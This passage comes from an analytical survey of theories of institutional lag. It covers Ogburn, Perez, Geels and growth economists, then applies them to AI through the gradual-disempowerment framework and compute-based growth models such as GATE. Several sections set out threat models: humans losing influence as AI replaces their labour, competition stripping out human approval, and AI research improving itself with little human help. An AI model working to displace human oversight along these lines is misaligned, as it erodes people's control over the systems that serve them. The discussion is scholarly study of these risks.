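(The two education laws applied to England and Wales.) The lag is 31 years if a law counts from when Parliament passes it, or 62 if it counts from when someone is paid to enforce it. The 1802 Act relied on unpaid local visitors and had little effect. Parliament still acted early relative to the economic effects of steam, because it sent inspectors into the mills before steam had made much difference to the economy as a whole. Campaigners were responding to the exhaustion they could see in children.

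Floyd Allport's 1924 review of Ogburn's book, *Social Change*, lists compulsory schooling beside child labour laws as a delayed adjustment to industrial life. The British evidence for this is thin. Allen notes that literacy and school attendance rose little during the industrial revolution and that the relative pay of different occupations stayed the same, which would be odd if employers had been short of educated workers. The mills may therefore not have needed the schooling law of 1870 any earlier. Prussia decreed compulsory schooling in 1763, when it had almost no factories, for reasons that had more to do with religion and obedience to the state than with industry.

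### When schools got ahead of technology

In the United States, mass secondary schooling came early enough to change the effects of technology. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe this in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). New technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools raise the supply, and the pay gap between educated and other workers depends on which grows faster. A common form of the model is

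ln(w₁/w₂) = (1/σ) [D − ln(N₁/N₂)]

where w₁ and N₁ are the wage and number of college-educated workers, w₂ and N₂ those of workers who finished only high school, D the strength of relative demand for the college-educated, and σ a measure of how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. Suppose σ is 1.6, which is close to Goldin and Katz's estimate. If D grows by 3 percent a year and relative supply by 4 percent, the wage ratio falls by about 0.6 percent a year. If the growth of supply slows to 2 percent, the ratio rises at the same pace.

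About 9 percent of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. Towns and school districts were responsible for most of this growth, building the schools and taxing themselves to pay for them. Demand for educated workers also grew, partly because electrified factories needed people who could read manuals and blueprints, but supply grew faster. The pay advantage of college graduates shrank in stages between 1915 and 1980. After that, the number of graduates grew more slowly, and by 2005 their pay advantage had returned to its 1915 level.

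Schooling therefore stayed ahead of technology for most of the century and fell behind at the end. But economists infer D from wages and numbers of workers rather than observing it directly, so they can mistake anything else that affects pay for technology. Goldin and Katz acknowledge that institutions such as unions and wage controls also mattered, especially in the 1940s and late 1970s.

### Ding on engineering skills

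In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained most from past technologies when they spread them quickly across the whole economy. In his view, this depended more on educating many ordinary engineers than on inventing the technology or leading its most glamorous industry.

One of his cases is the competition between the United States and Germany from 1870 to 1914. Germany was stronger in science and dominated synthetic dyes, the major new industry of the day. By 1914 its firms made well over four-fifths of the world's supply. Yet the United States became the most productive economy, so a lead in new industries did not decide the outcome.

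Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal accurately enough to make parts interchangeable. American gunmakers developed the method, and mechanics carried it into sewing machines, bicycles and then cars. These industries needed much the same skills. In 1862 Congress granted the states land to fund colleges that would teach agriculture and the "mechanic arts". Mechanical engineers formed a national society in 1880, and common standards for things like screw threads let mechanics trained in one industry work in another. Better dyes, by contrast, were of little use to firms that made ploughs. Electricity cannot explain the American lead, because most factories electrified too late.

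The case is a good corrective to histories that focus mainly on inventors, but it is less convincing as proof that skills were decisive. American manufacturers also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and expensive labour, all of which would encourage the use of machines. Germany trained many engineers too, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that skills spread more widely among ordinary workshops in the United States. Ding's other main cases are Britain in the first industrial revolution and the competition between the United States and Japan in computing, and three contests between great powers are too few to separate so many causes. Still, the land-grant colleges came before most of the industries that later hired their graduates, which is evidence against a simple theory that institutions lag behind technology.

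### Mokyr on the culture that came first

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that a change in beliefs about knowledge preceded industrialisation and helped to cause it. In the seventeenth century, followers of Francis Bacon came to think that people could understand nature and ought to use that understanding to improve their lives. Scholars published their results and let others test them. Thinkers persecuted by one ruler could often move to another's territory, which made new ideas hard to suppress. In the eighteenth century, lectures, encyclopaedias and local societies took this knowledge to manufacturers and mechanics.

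Mokyr separates knowing how nature works from knowing how to make something. A craftsman can follow a recipe without understanding it, but soon runs out of ways to improve it. Mokyr often uses examples like the steam engine. Evangelista Torricelli showed in the 1640s that the air presses down on everything, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine in which that pressure drove a piston into a partial vacuum. Crafts takes Mokyr's main point to be that innovation kept going during the Industrial Revolution, whereas earlier it had faded.

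Mokyr's argument does not by itself explain why Britain industrialised first, since much of Europe shared the new attitude to knowledge. His answer is that Britain had more mechanics able to turn an idea into a working machine, which brings him close to Ding. Science also contributed less than his account might suggest. Crafts observes that people did not understand the steam engine well in its early decades. Allen argues instead that British inventors built labour-saving machines because labour was expensive and coal was cheap. The two explanations can both be true, since Allen's concerns why a machine was worth inventing and Mokyr's concerns why anyone was able to invent it. Mokyr's is much harder to test, because wages survive in account books, while evidence of what people believed comes mostly from the educated few who wrote it down.

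### Objections to the idea of lag

Early critics of Ogburn complained that a lag depends on the opinion of whoever measures it. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea survived this criticism, suggests that many social scientists liked it because it let them take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. Ogburn's threshold for accidents supports the complaint, because calling a law fifty years late requires a judgment about when it should have come.

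Ogburn's defenders can reply that he called adjustment a relative matter and never required a perfect standard. Two sets of rules can be compared by results that most people care about, such as how many injured workers receive compensation. In one large group of American steel plants, the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, as the new laws spread, though safety campaigns had other causes too. This is a good answer to the charge that Ogburn merely preferred the new laws, but it doesn't establish when the old ones became inadequate. Comparing countries avoids that problem. Germany passed a compensation law in the 1880s, so the United States was about thirty years behind Germany, whether or not it should have acted sooner.

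Describing these changes as lag also makes a political fight sound like slow adjustment. As accidents multiplied, American judges developed defences that protected employers. A worker could lose a case because he had accepted a dangerous job, had been careless, or had been injured by a fellow worker. Courts struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York, and Missouri's voters repealed theirs in a referendum. The people in these examples, all from Ogburn's own account, understood the new conditions but disagreed about who should pay for them. O'Connor points out that British workers faced the industrial revolution without universal suffrage or legal trade unions.

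The economic historian Karl Polanyi put conflict at the centre of his account. In his "double movement", which an essay from the R Street Institute summarises, markets expand and society then pushes back to restore stability. This is compatible with Ogburn's idea of a lag, since politics may explain how long the lag lasts. But if the delay depends on who has power, a lag of fifty years in one country is little help in predicting how long the next lag will last, or whether a matching law will be passed at all.

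The other common objection is that Ogburn made technology the first cause. Prussian schools, American colleges and Mokyr's followers of Bacon all changed before the technologies in question. But Ogburn wrote that the order was not a universal rule, that people with enough foresight could adapt in advance, and that art or education might change while material conditions stayed the same. His claim was about how often technology changes first in modern times, and a few chosen cases on either side can't settle it.

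Later writers kept the general picture, and the economist Carlota Perez described such mismatches as a regular phase of every technological revolution. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a sympathetic memorial from the Society for the History of Technology, points out that continual invention creates new lags as old ones end. If rules take about fifty years to adjust and a technology that requires new rules arrives every twenty, a country will always be adjusting to two or three technologies at once.

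## Which frameworks cover all four kinds of change?

After Ogburn, who measured one lag at a time, several writers tried to explain how technology, the economy, institutions and culture change together, and why they often change at different speeds. The best known older attempts are Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions, Christopher Freeman and Francisco Louçã's history of capitalism, and Frank Geels's multi-level perspective. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is a newer attempt that focuses on AI. All four are verbal frameworks, which name causes and put them in order without equations, though other researchers have since written equations for parts of them.

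### Perez's technological revolutions

Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771. She defines a revolution as a group of related new technologies that also changes the industries around it. Each revolution has a cheap input with many uses, such as coal, steel, oil or microchips, and usually new infrastructure, such as railways or the internet.

In Perez's (2009) *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, the sequence starts in business, where firms experiment with the new input until the most profitable methods become common sense among managers, engineers and bankers. She calls this common sense a techno-economic paradigm. In the age of the car, it included the assembly line, the standard product and a hierarchy in which everyone had a fixed task. Meanwhile, investors rush in during an installation period of two or three decades, when financiers largely decide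 where the money goes, income inequality grows and speculation ends in a crash.

The crash leads to the turning point, a recession in which governments come under pressure to control finance and build institutions that suit the new technology. If they succeed, a deployment period of another two or three decades follows. Producers now lead investment, and more people share in the gains. Eventually markets fill up, productivity gains shrink and the next revolution begins.

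Institutions change slowly in this account because they have no competitors, whereas a firm with outdated methods loses customers. In the 1960s, government ministries had much the same manuals and hierarchies as big manufacturers. Companies have since become looser networks, and ministries have been slow to follow. Perez puts the typical delay at twenty to thirty years and finds that public bodies adapt only under political pressure. Once they have adapted, their new habits obstruct the next revolution.

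Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, gives these dates:

| Starting event | Revolution | Recession at the turning point | Years from start to recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771, Arkwright's mill at Cromford | Mechanised cotton, canals | 1793–97 | 22 |
| 1829, trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | Steam and railways | 1848–50 | 19 |
| 1875, Carnegie's steel plant | Steel, electricity, heavy engineering | 1890–95 | 15 |
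| 1908, Ford's Model T | Oil, cars, mass production | 1929–33 (to 1943 in the US) | 21 |
| 1971, Intel's microprocessor | Computers and telecommunications | 2000–03, and again from 2008 | 29 |

The gaps between the starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, so the scheme is only a loose guide to timing. Perez admits that the dating is "fuzzy" and says that what recurs is the type of process. Anyone applying the scheme also has some freedom in choosing the crash, since the third revolution had several, most of them outside the leading economies.

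The current revolution fits Perez's pattern worst. The newsletter Stratechery points out that her 2002 book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point. She later extended the turning point to include the 2008 financial crisis, and in March 2019 she wrote that the world was still in the equivalent of the 1930s. That makes the turning point at least 19 years long, longer than any other in the table.

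Electricity also fits Perez's dates poorly. She puts the electric motor in the third revolution, but American factories got their big productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, when by her dates the fourth revolution was approaching its crash. She allows revolutions to overlap, and she lists the spread of electricity to all homes and factories under the fourth. This removes some of the conflict but makes the boundaries between revolutions harder to check.

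Perez and Murray Leach (2021), in *Technological Revolutions*, argue that such periodisations cannot be judged correct or incorrect, because they are theories and each divides history to answer its own question. This is a fair defence if the periods are only used to organise the past. But Perez also recommends the sequence as guidance for governments, and a government that wants to know whether a boom is coming needs dates that can be tested against events.

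### Freeman and Louçã's five systems

Freeman worked closely with Perez, and his book with Louçã, *As Time Goes By* (2001), covers the same five revolutions. It divides society into science, technology, the economy, politics and culture. Each is partly independent and has its own way of selecting what survives. For example, scientists keep theories that pass tests, and firms keep products that sell.

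None of the five has priority over the others. As Perez recounts, Freeman thought that growth is fastest when the five support one another, and that a poor fit between them can slow or prevent it. He hoped this would explain why some countries forge ahead while others catch up or fall behind. The Soviet Union of the 1970s, for example, had excellent scientists and spent heavily on research, but its factory managers had to meet a production plan and gained little by trying anything new.

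Freeman and Louçã follow each group of technologies through six phases, from the first laboratory work to a long final period alongside newer competitors. The crisis comes in the third phase, when the technologies are growing explosively but the rules, skills and industries of the previous era are still in place. All six phases together can take more than a century, but the technologies have a major influence on the economy only in the middle four.

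The two authors also kept the older idea that economic growth rises and falls in long waves of about fifty years. Perez abandoned this idea, partly because it put the booming 1920s in a downswing. She now tracks how far a technology has spread instead of how fast GDP is growing.

Freeman and Louçã's scheme is the only one of the four that gives science a place of its own, and it keeps politics separate from culture. But it has no measure of how well its five systems fit together. A historian who infers a mismatch from slow growth cannot then use the mismatch to explain the slow growth. Freeman and Louçã distrusted purely statistical history and argued that recurring patterns, such as those in strikes or unusually high profits, can be understood only in their historical context. A careful historian can show that a particular law held back a particular industry without using national growth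 figures, but only case by case and after the fact.

### Geels's niches, regimes and landscape

Geels, a Dutch scholar of innovation, usually studies one sector, such as shipping or electricity, rather than a whole economy. His central concept is the regime, the established way of meeting some need. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a regime as a fairly stable combination of technologies, infrastructure, markets, institutions, users' habits and cultural expectations. New technologies start in niches, small protected markets where a product can survive while it is still poor or expensive. The landscape around both consists of large-scale conditions that nobody in the sector controls, such as wars, population growth and political ideologies.

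In a 2002 article, Geels applied this to the change from sail to steam in British shipping. Early steamships burned too much coal to carry cargo across oceans at a profit, but they were useful as harbour tugs, and from the late 1830s the British government paid steamship companies to carry mail. These niches gave engineers time to improve the ships. Then the Irish famine and the California gold rush sent huge numbers of emigrants to sea, and many would pay for a faster and more predictable voyage. The Suez Canal, opened in 1869, gave steamships a further advantage because sailing ships could hardly use it. Even so, steam took most of the nineteenth century to replace sail.

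A change of regime therefore needs both a niche technology that is good enough and outside pressure that weakens the old way of doing things. The levels also change at different speeds. People in a niche can try a new design every year, while a regime usually takes decades to change. Most of the landscape changes even more slowly, though a war can alter it suddenly.

In accounting, the regime would include licensing law, hourly fees, the years accountants spend in junior roles, and lenders' trust in a professional's signature. Small businesses that need no audit and already use software to do their bookkeeping are a possible niche.

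Frans Berkhout, Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling objected in 2004 that researchers could define a regime at several sizes. For example, if software takes over the monthly accounts, the regime of bookkeeping has collapsed, but the broader regime of company reporting, which includes annual accounts and audits, has only changed one of its inputs. Geels replied in 2011 that researchers should first choose what to study and then define the levels for it. That works for a single study, but not for comparing how long transitions take, because a narrow regime will generally change faster than a broad one.

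### Gradual disempowerment

The three older frameworks take it for granted that people will still do most of the work once a transition is over. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if they did not. Their argument concerns the economy, culture and states, and it has six steps:

1. These systems now give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
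2. People influence the systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one tends to spread.
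6. If people lose enough influence everywhere, they can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and may be unable to secure even basic necessities.

The dependence on people is easiest to see in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP and that workers receive about 60 percent of GDP, so people are both the main customers and the main suppliers. Culture has depended on people too, because ideas could spread only through them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and answer one another could keep such a belief in circulation. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. The closest existing parallel to a government that needs its people less is the oil state, whose rulers can live on oil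 revenue and have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Expectations can speed this up. If students think software will do accounting, fewer train as accountants, and firms then have another reason to buy the software.

The framework differs most from a forecast of jobs or wages in its fifth step. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on taxing their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another. Rules against harmful AI-made media carry a similar risk, because they give a government more control over what citizens hear about it.

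Norway is a difficult case for the comparison with oil states. It found oil in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was already a stable democracy and still taxes its workers heavily, so it never stopped needing them. That answer is reasonable, but it shows how little we can learn from history about the third step. No state has ever done without human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen what happens when the need for people disappears.

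### How well do societies serve people now?

Other critics reject Kulveit and colleagues' starting claim that present systems work fairly well. They say that the paper offers little evidence for this and that many societies already serve a minority. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) supports this criticism. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, and found that when most citizens disagreed with the rich or with organised interests, the majority generally lost. If that is typical, AI will arrive in countries where people already have trouble correcting their governments, and the decline could be faster than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

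In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues say they claim only that some mechanisms now protect human interests and that AI threatens those mechanisms, not that present systems are just or satisfy people completely. Their argument that AI could reduce human influence still holds, but how soon the loss would become serious remains open because it depends on how much influence people have now.

Gilens and Page also found that ordinary Americans often got the policies they wanted, because the rich wanted them too. Kulveit and colleagues define a well-aligned system as one that satisfies what people want, so by their definition this outcome counts as a success, even though ordinary Americans had little influence on it. A measure of satisfaction alone could therefore stay high long after people had lost their influence.

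### Recent applications to AI

Wladawsky-Berger quotes a 2024 article in which Perez treats AI as part of the information revolution that began half a century ago. If she is right, institutional reform is already overdue and a period of broad prosperity could follow it fairly soon. If AI has instead begun a sixth revolution, her scheme implies a new installation period, another crash and decades of adjustment. AI runs on microchips and the internet, which supports Perez's view, but cheap machine reasoning might itself be a new input comparable to coal or oil.

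Herrera applies Geels's idea of a regime to AI as a whole. In his F-I-C-P framework, finance pays for infrastructure such as data centres, infrastructure makes technical capability possible, and capability may or may not lead to productivity. Expected productivity then attracts more finance, which closes a feedback loop.

Trouble starts when expected productivity is much higher than what firms achieve. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 percent interest to build a data centre that it expects to earn $1.2 billion a year. If the centre earns only $400 million, that won't cover the $600 million the company owes in annual interest, so it has to borrow more or press its customers to automate faster. This pattern resembles Perez's installation period, although Herrera does not claim that a crash must follow.

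Four conditions affect whether capability turns into productivity: an organisation's ability to absorb new methods, its willingness to redesign jobs, the concentration of control over computing and capital, and the speed at which institutions adapt. Governance acts on every stage. Herrera states that these are conceptual propositions that nobody has yet tested against data.

The F-I-C-P framework covers money in much more detail than culture, which it treats mainly as expectations, trust and legitimacy. It also departs a long way from Geels's concept of a regime. Geels's regimes are fairly stable, whereas AI changes from month to month. His regimes also sit within a wider landscape, but an AI regime that includes finance, work, schools and defence leaves very little outside it to serve as one.

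Shin (2026), in *What Capital After Labor?*, studies a much smaller regime, the practice of paying and judging staff by their hours. Shin expects firms to switch to judging output once AI does enough of the work, and looks for early signs of strain in 365 Korean companies. Their selling and administrative costs rose from 18.26 percent of revenue in 2018 to 20.10 percent in 2024. This rise is weak evidence about AI, because the figure had already reached 20.06 percent in 2020, before generative AI was in wide use, and then fell for two years.

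Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, builds on Kulveit and colleagues but argues that the damage starts with culture. People notice when they lose a job, but if AI changes what they want, they may not feel that they have lost anything. Their changed values lead to laws that speed up the adoption of AI, which changes their values further. Sahoo's main evidence is the influence of social media on politics, which makes a cultural route plausible without showing that it comes first. To deal with differences in speed, Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to review cultural uses of AI every 18 months. Because companies release products faster than that, they would also need permission before launching any new type of product.

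### Comparing the four

The last column of the table lists possible tests, most of which the original authors did not propose themselves.

| Framework | Systems covered | Timescale | What drives change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | Technology, finance, production and institutions, with culture mostly as shared business sense | 33 to 63 years between revolutions, with public bodies 20 to 30 years behind firms | Cheap inputs and the search for profit, then political pressure after a crash | A new technology brings broad prosperity without any reform of finance or institutions |
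| Freeman and Louçã | Science, technology, economy, politics, culture | Waves of about 50 years, and over a century for a technology's whole life | How well the five systems fit together | Decades of fast growth in a country whose systems historians had already judged a poor fit |
| Geels | The technology, markets, rules and habits of one sector, plus outside conditions | Usually decades | Better niche technologies combined with outside pressure | A niche technology replaces a stable regime that was under no outside pressure |
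| Kulveit and colleagues | Economy, culture and states, with AI progress mostly taken as given | Gradual, with no dates | Competition to replace people with AI | People keep their influence and living standards for decades after AI has taken over most work |

Perez disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what follows a crisis. Perez expects public pressure to make governments reform, after which the gains spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the strikes, taxes and votes that give the public its power to press for change. If a parliament responded to mass unemployment by sharing out the profits of AI companies, Perez could call it a successful turning point, while Kulveit and colleagues would worry that citizens had become dependent on the state. The vote would not settle which of them was right, because it would take another ten or twenty years to find out whether citizens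 could still make the government change the policy.

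## What do models linking AI progress to economic growth include and leave out?

The frameworks of Perez, Geels, and Kulveit and colleagues are verbal, so they can't be used to calculate how fast an economy would change. Other researchers have built models that can, but most cover only technology and the economy. One of the most detailed is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) call it an integrated assessment model because it joins an engineering account of AI to a standard growth model. In its three modules, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested.

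### From investment to computing power

GATE measures AI resources as effective compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations computers can perform in a year, adjusted for how well the software uses them:

C = Q · S

where C is effective compute, Q the physical computing stock and S the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a company train the same system with half the operations, S has doubled. About 30 percent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

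Research improves both chips and software. For chips, the equation is

(dH/dt) / H = θ · H⁻ᵠ · Rᵏ

where H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware buys, R is yearly spending on chip research, and θ, φ and k are constants. Progress gets harder as chips improve, and extra spending brings diminishing returns. At the default k of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the rate of improvement by only about a tenth, from 27.5 to roughly 30 percent a year. Software follows an equation of the same form, but better software improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only new purchases.

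Buying chips quickly is expensive, because chip factories take about two years to build. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost. If x is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost as a multiple of the normal price is

[(1 + a·x)ᵐ − 1] / (m·a·x)

with default values of 2 for a and 4 for m. Adding 10 percent to the stock costs about a third more than the normal price, adding 50 percent costs 3.75 times as much, and adding 100 percent costs ten times as much.

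### From computing power to automated tasks

The second module arranges all the work in the economy along a line, from the tasks that are easiest for AI to the hardest. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on the largest training run so far:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log Cₜ − log C₁) / (log C₂ − log C₁)

Here Cₜ is the effective compute of that training run, adjusted upwards because a system can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. Below the threshold C₁, the share stays at its starting value f₀ (10 percent by default). At C₂, AI can do all tasks. The default settings put C₁ at about 10³⁰·⁵ operations and C₂ at 10³⁶·⁵, so every tenfold increase in compute between them automates another 15 percent of tasks.

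Erdil and colleagues took C₂ from an earlier estimate by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain and biological evolution as guides. They allow it to range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a factor of a hundred million, so any date the model produces is very uncertain. The equation also assumes that AI will eventually do all work if society buys enough compute. GATE can therefore be used to estimate how full automation would affect growth, but its results are not evidence that full automation will happen.

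Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" doing it is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to match one person. By default, the hardest task needs a billion times as much compute per digital worker as the easiest.

### From automated tasks to output

The third module uses a slightly modified version of the textbook production function, which gives output Y from total factor productivity A, labour L and capital K. At the default settings,

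Y = A · L⁰·⁶⁵ · K⁰·³⁵

where L combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks. A stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding workers and never by speeding up scientific discovery in general. Tasks complement one another, which means that plentiful work on some tasks cannot fully make up for scarce work on others. An unlimited supply of AI bookkeepers, for example, is of limited use if every set of accounts has to wait for a human auditor.

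How much the remaining human tasks hold back output depends on what displaced workers do. GATE offers two extremes, in which displaced workers either all move immediately and at no cost to tasks that AI cannot yet do, or never work again. The table gives the highest possible output at the default settings, as a multiple of output with no automation, assuming unlimited digital workers and fixed capital.

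| Share of tasks automated | No displaced worker finds other work | All displaced workers move at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 |

An 80 percent rise in output over three years would mean growth of about 22 percent a year. Partial automation is therefore enough for extraordinary growth in this model, even when displaced workers contribute nothing. Real labour markets lie between the two extremes because people retrain, search for jobs and move house. Erdil and colleagues leave these steps to later versions of the model.

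### A single planner who knows the future

One imaginary planner makes every decision in GATE. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital, and divides compute between training AI systems and running them. The planner's aim is to maximise

∫ e^−(β − n)t · (c¹⁻ᵑ − 1) / (1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 percent a year), n is population growth, and η determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. To solve the model, a computer adjusts the planner's decisions over about 160 simulated years until this total stops rising. In the default version the planner knows in advance exactly how automation will proceed.

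Erdil and colleagues chose a planner so that they would not have to guess how AI companies will compete. This also leaves out most of politics, because the model has one representative household and everyone consumes the same amount. In the model, a worker who never finds another job is no poorer than the owner of a data centre, and so has no reason to vote for a change in the law. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes the related criticism that models which judge the future only by consumption, utility or survival leave out other things people value, such as health, security, relationships and control over their own lives.

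Two optional add-ons make the planner less well informed. The first accounts for private companies doing too little research because they ignore its spillovers. It makes the planner underestimate the return on research, draw up one plan and keep to it even when the research turns out better than expected.

The second add-on makes the planner uncertain about how much work AI will be able to do. For example, the planner might give a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, 30 percent that it will stop at four-fifths, and 20 percent that it will reach all of them. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the first possibility is ruled out, and the paper's formula raises the other two to 60 and 40 percent. (Epoch AI's documentation gives 55 and 45 for the same example.) This uncertainty delays investment, even though automation in every simulation reaches the highest level the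 planner thought possible.

### Results with and without frictions

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under the model's default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of them. Epoch AI says that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts.

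With both add-ons switched on, and under the assumption that no displaced worker finds other work, growth fell to 12 percent a year at the point where AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years. Growth still became explosive near full automation. The spillover add-on alone hardly changed initial investment, but adding uncertainty to it reduced AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent.

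Investment is the easiest of these results to check, and GATE puts it far above actual investment even with the frictions. Potlogea and Ho compare it with the Stargate project, a commitment of $500 billion spread over several years. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that the harms of AI development count against this. They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or may follow one another and assume that life will go on as usual. GATE has no variables for these institutional and cultural explanations. The gap may therefore reflect what the model leaves out, but GATE cannot be used to estimate how much of the gap this explains.

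### Golub's review and the authors' own list of limitations

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended it for a good economics journal. He particularly liked its distinction between software improvements, which apply to all existing chips, and hardware improvements, which apply only to new ones. His main doubt about the predictions was that the model uses one fixed number for how well tasks substitute for one another, when the relationship between people and AI could change during the transition. For example, AI systems that start out doing routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them.

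Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, which he thought would be cheap to add and could change the timing of automation a good deal. He questioned whether society really does too little AI research. Companies ignore the benefits to others, but they also ignore the harms, including loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. Even if GATE counted political instability as a cost, though, it would still have no way to calculate when instability occurs or what governments do about it. (Golub disagreed with the authors outright on only one point, the idea that society can "accumulate" digital workers. It accumulates chips and algorithms, he argued, and people switch the workers on and off as they need them.)

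Several of the limitations that Erdil and colleagues list make growth in the model too slow. The most important is that AI does not speed up research outside chips and software. Other limitations could make growth too fast, such as the lack of any limit on training data. When Epoch AI (2025) announced the model, it added that AI without a body would need robots to do physical work. The model's list of tasks is also fixed, so no new kinds of human work appear. And the model has no markets, so it has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones.

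Erdil and colleagues say that later versions of their model may include institutional rules that limit the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges. Users can already impose a tax on chips or a cap on the size of training runs, but they set these before the simulation starts, and the settings stay the same however many people lose their jobs.

### Davidson and the AI Futures Project

GATE took its link between compute and automation from Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson gave about even odds that going from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would take less than three years. In his model, AI also does some of the research on chips and software, whereas in GATE, research depends on how much the planner spends on it, regardless of whether people or AI do the work.

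In Davidson's model, which has no planner, spending on AI grows at one rate until people notice its economic potential, which he calls "waking up", and then at a faster rate. This is a crude model of public attention, in which attention leads to more investment but never to calls for restrictions. The model also leaves out a good deal of institutional change because of how Davidson defines the tasks AI can readily do. He counts a task if organisations that made it a priority could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. American factory owners took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, so a forecast that starts from this definition omits much of the delay.

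The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released its current model at the end of 2025 and has updated it since. The model covers the research department of a leading AI company. Software progress depends on how many experiments the company can run and how well its researchers choose them ("research taste"). The number of experiments depends on programming work and computing power. In the model, AI first takes over the programming, then matches the best human researchers in taste, and finally improves itself with little human help. The growth of computing power and of the human research staff is set outside the model.

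This model's equations leave out households, courts and voters. The same group's scenario, *AI 2027*, includes presidents, protests and opinion polls, though, so the group does think politics matters.

### Feedback loops in AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. They use elasticities, which measure how much one quantity changes, in percent, when another rises by 1 percent. If A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and C is now the capability of AI systems, progress accelerates by itself when

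ε₁ + ε₂ · ε₃ > 1

The first term, ε₁, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, which can be weak because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The second term, ε₂ε₃, is the feedback through AI systems. Better algorithms make the systems more capable (ε₃), and more capable systems help find better algorithms (ε₂). If ε₁ is 0.5, ε₂ is 0.8 and ε₃ is 0.4, the total is 0.82 and acceleration fades. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, so that ε₂ is 1.6, the total is 1.14 and progress speeds up.

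Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised research productivity at AI companies by 9 percent since coding agents launched. This estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be inaccurate, and the effect seems to be growing. Progress can still be fast below the threshold because companies are adding chips and staff.

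Richer versions of the model include shortages of people, data and compute, and a loop in which economic growth pays for more computing power. They leave out law, though Cunningham and colleagues warn in the text that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, that they are interested in the subject because they want to forecast capabilities. Leaving out most of society is reasonable for that purpose, at least until society starts to limit the research.

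The method could include such a limit. If more capable AI causes more accidents, accidents lead to restrictions, and restrictions slow research, these effects form another loop, with a negative product. A product of −0.2 would lower the total in the second example from 1.14 to 0.94, and acceleration would no longer sustain itself. The loop's product and the number of years before a restriction takes effect are hard to estimate.

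### What happens to institutions and culture in each model

| Model | Absent | Fixed from outside | Hidden inside something else |
|---|---|---|---|
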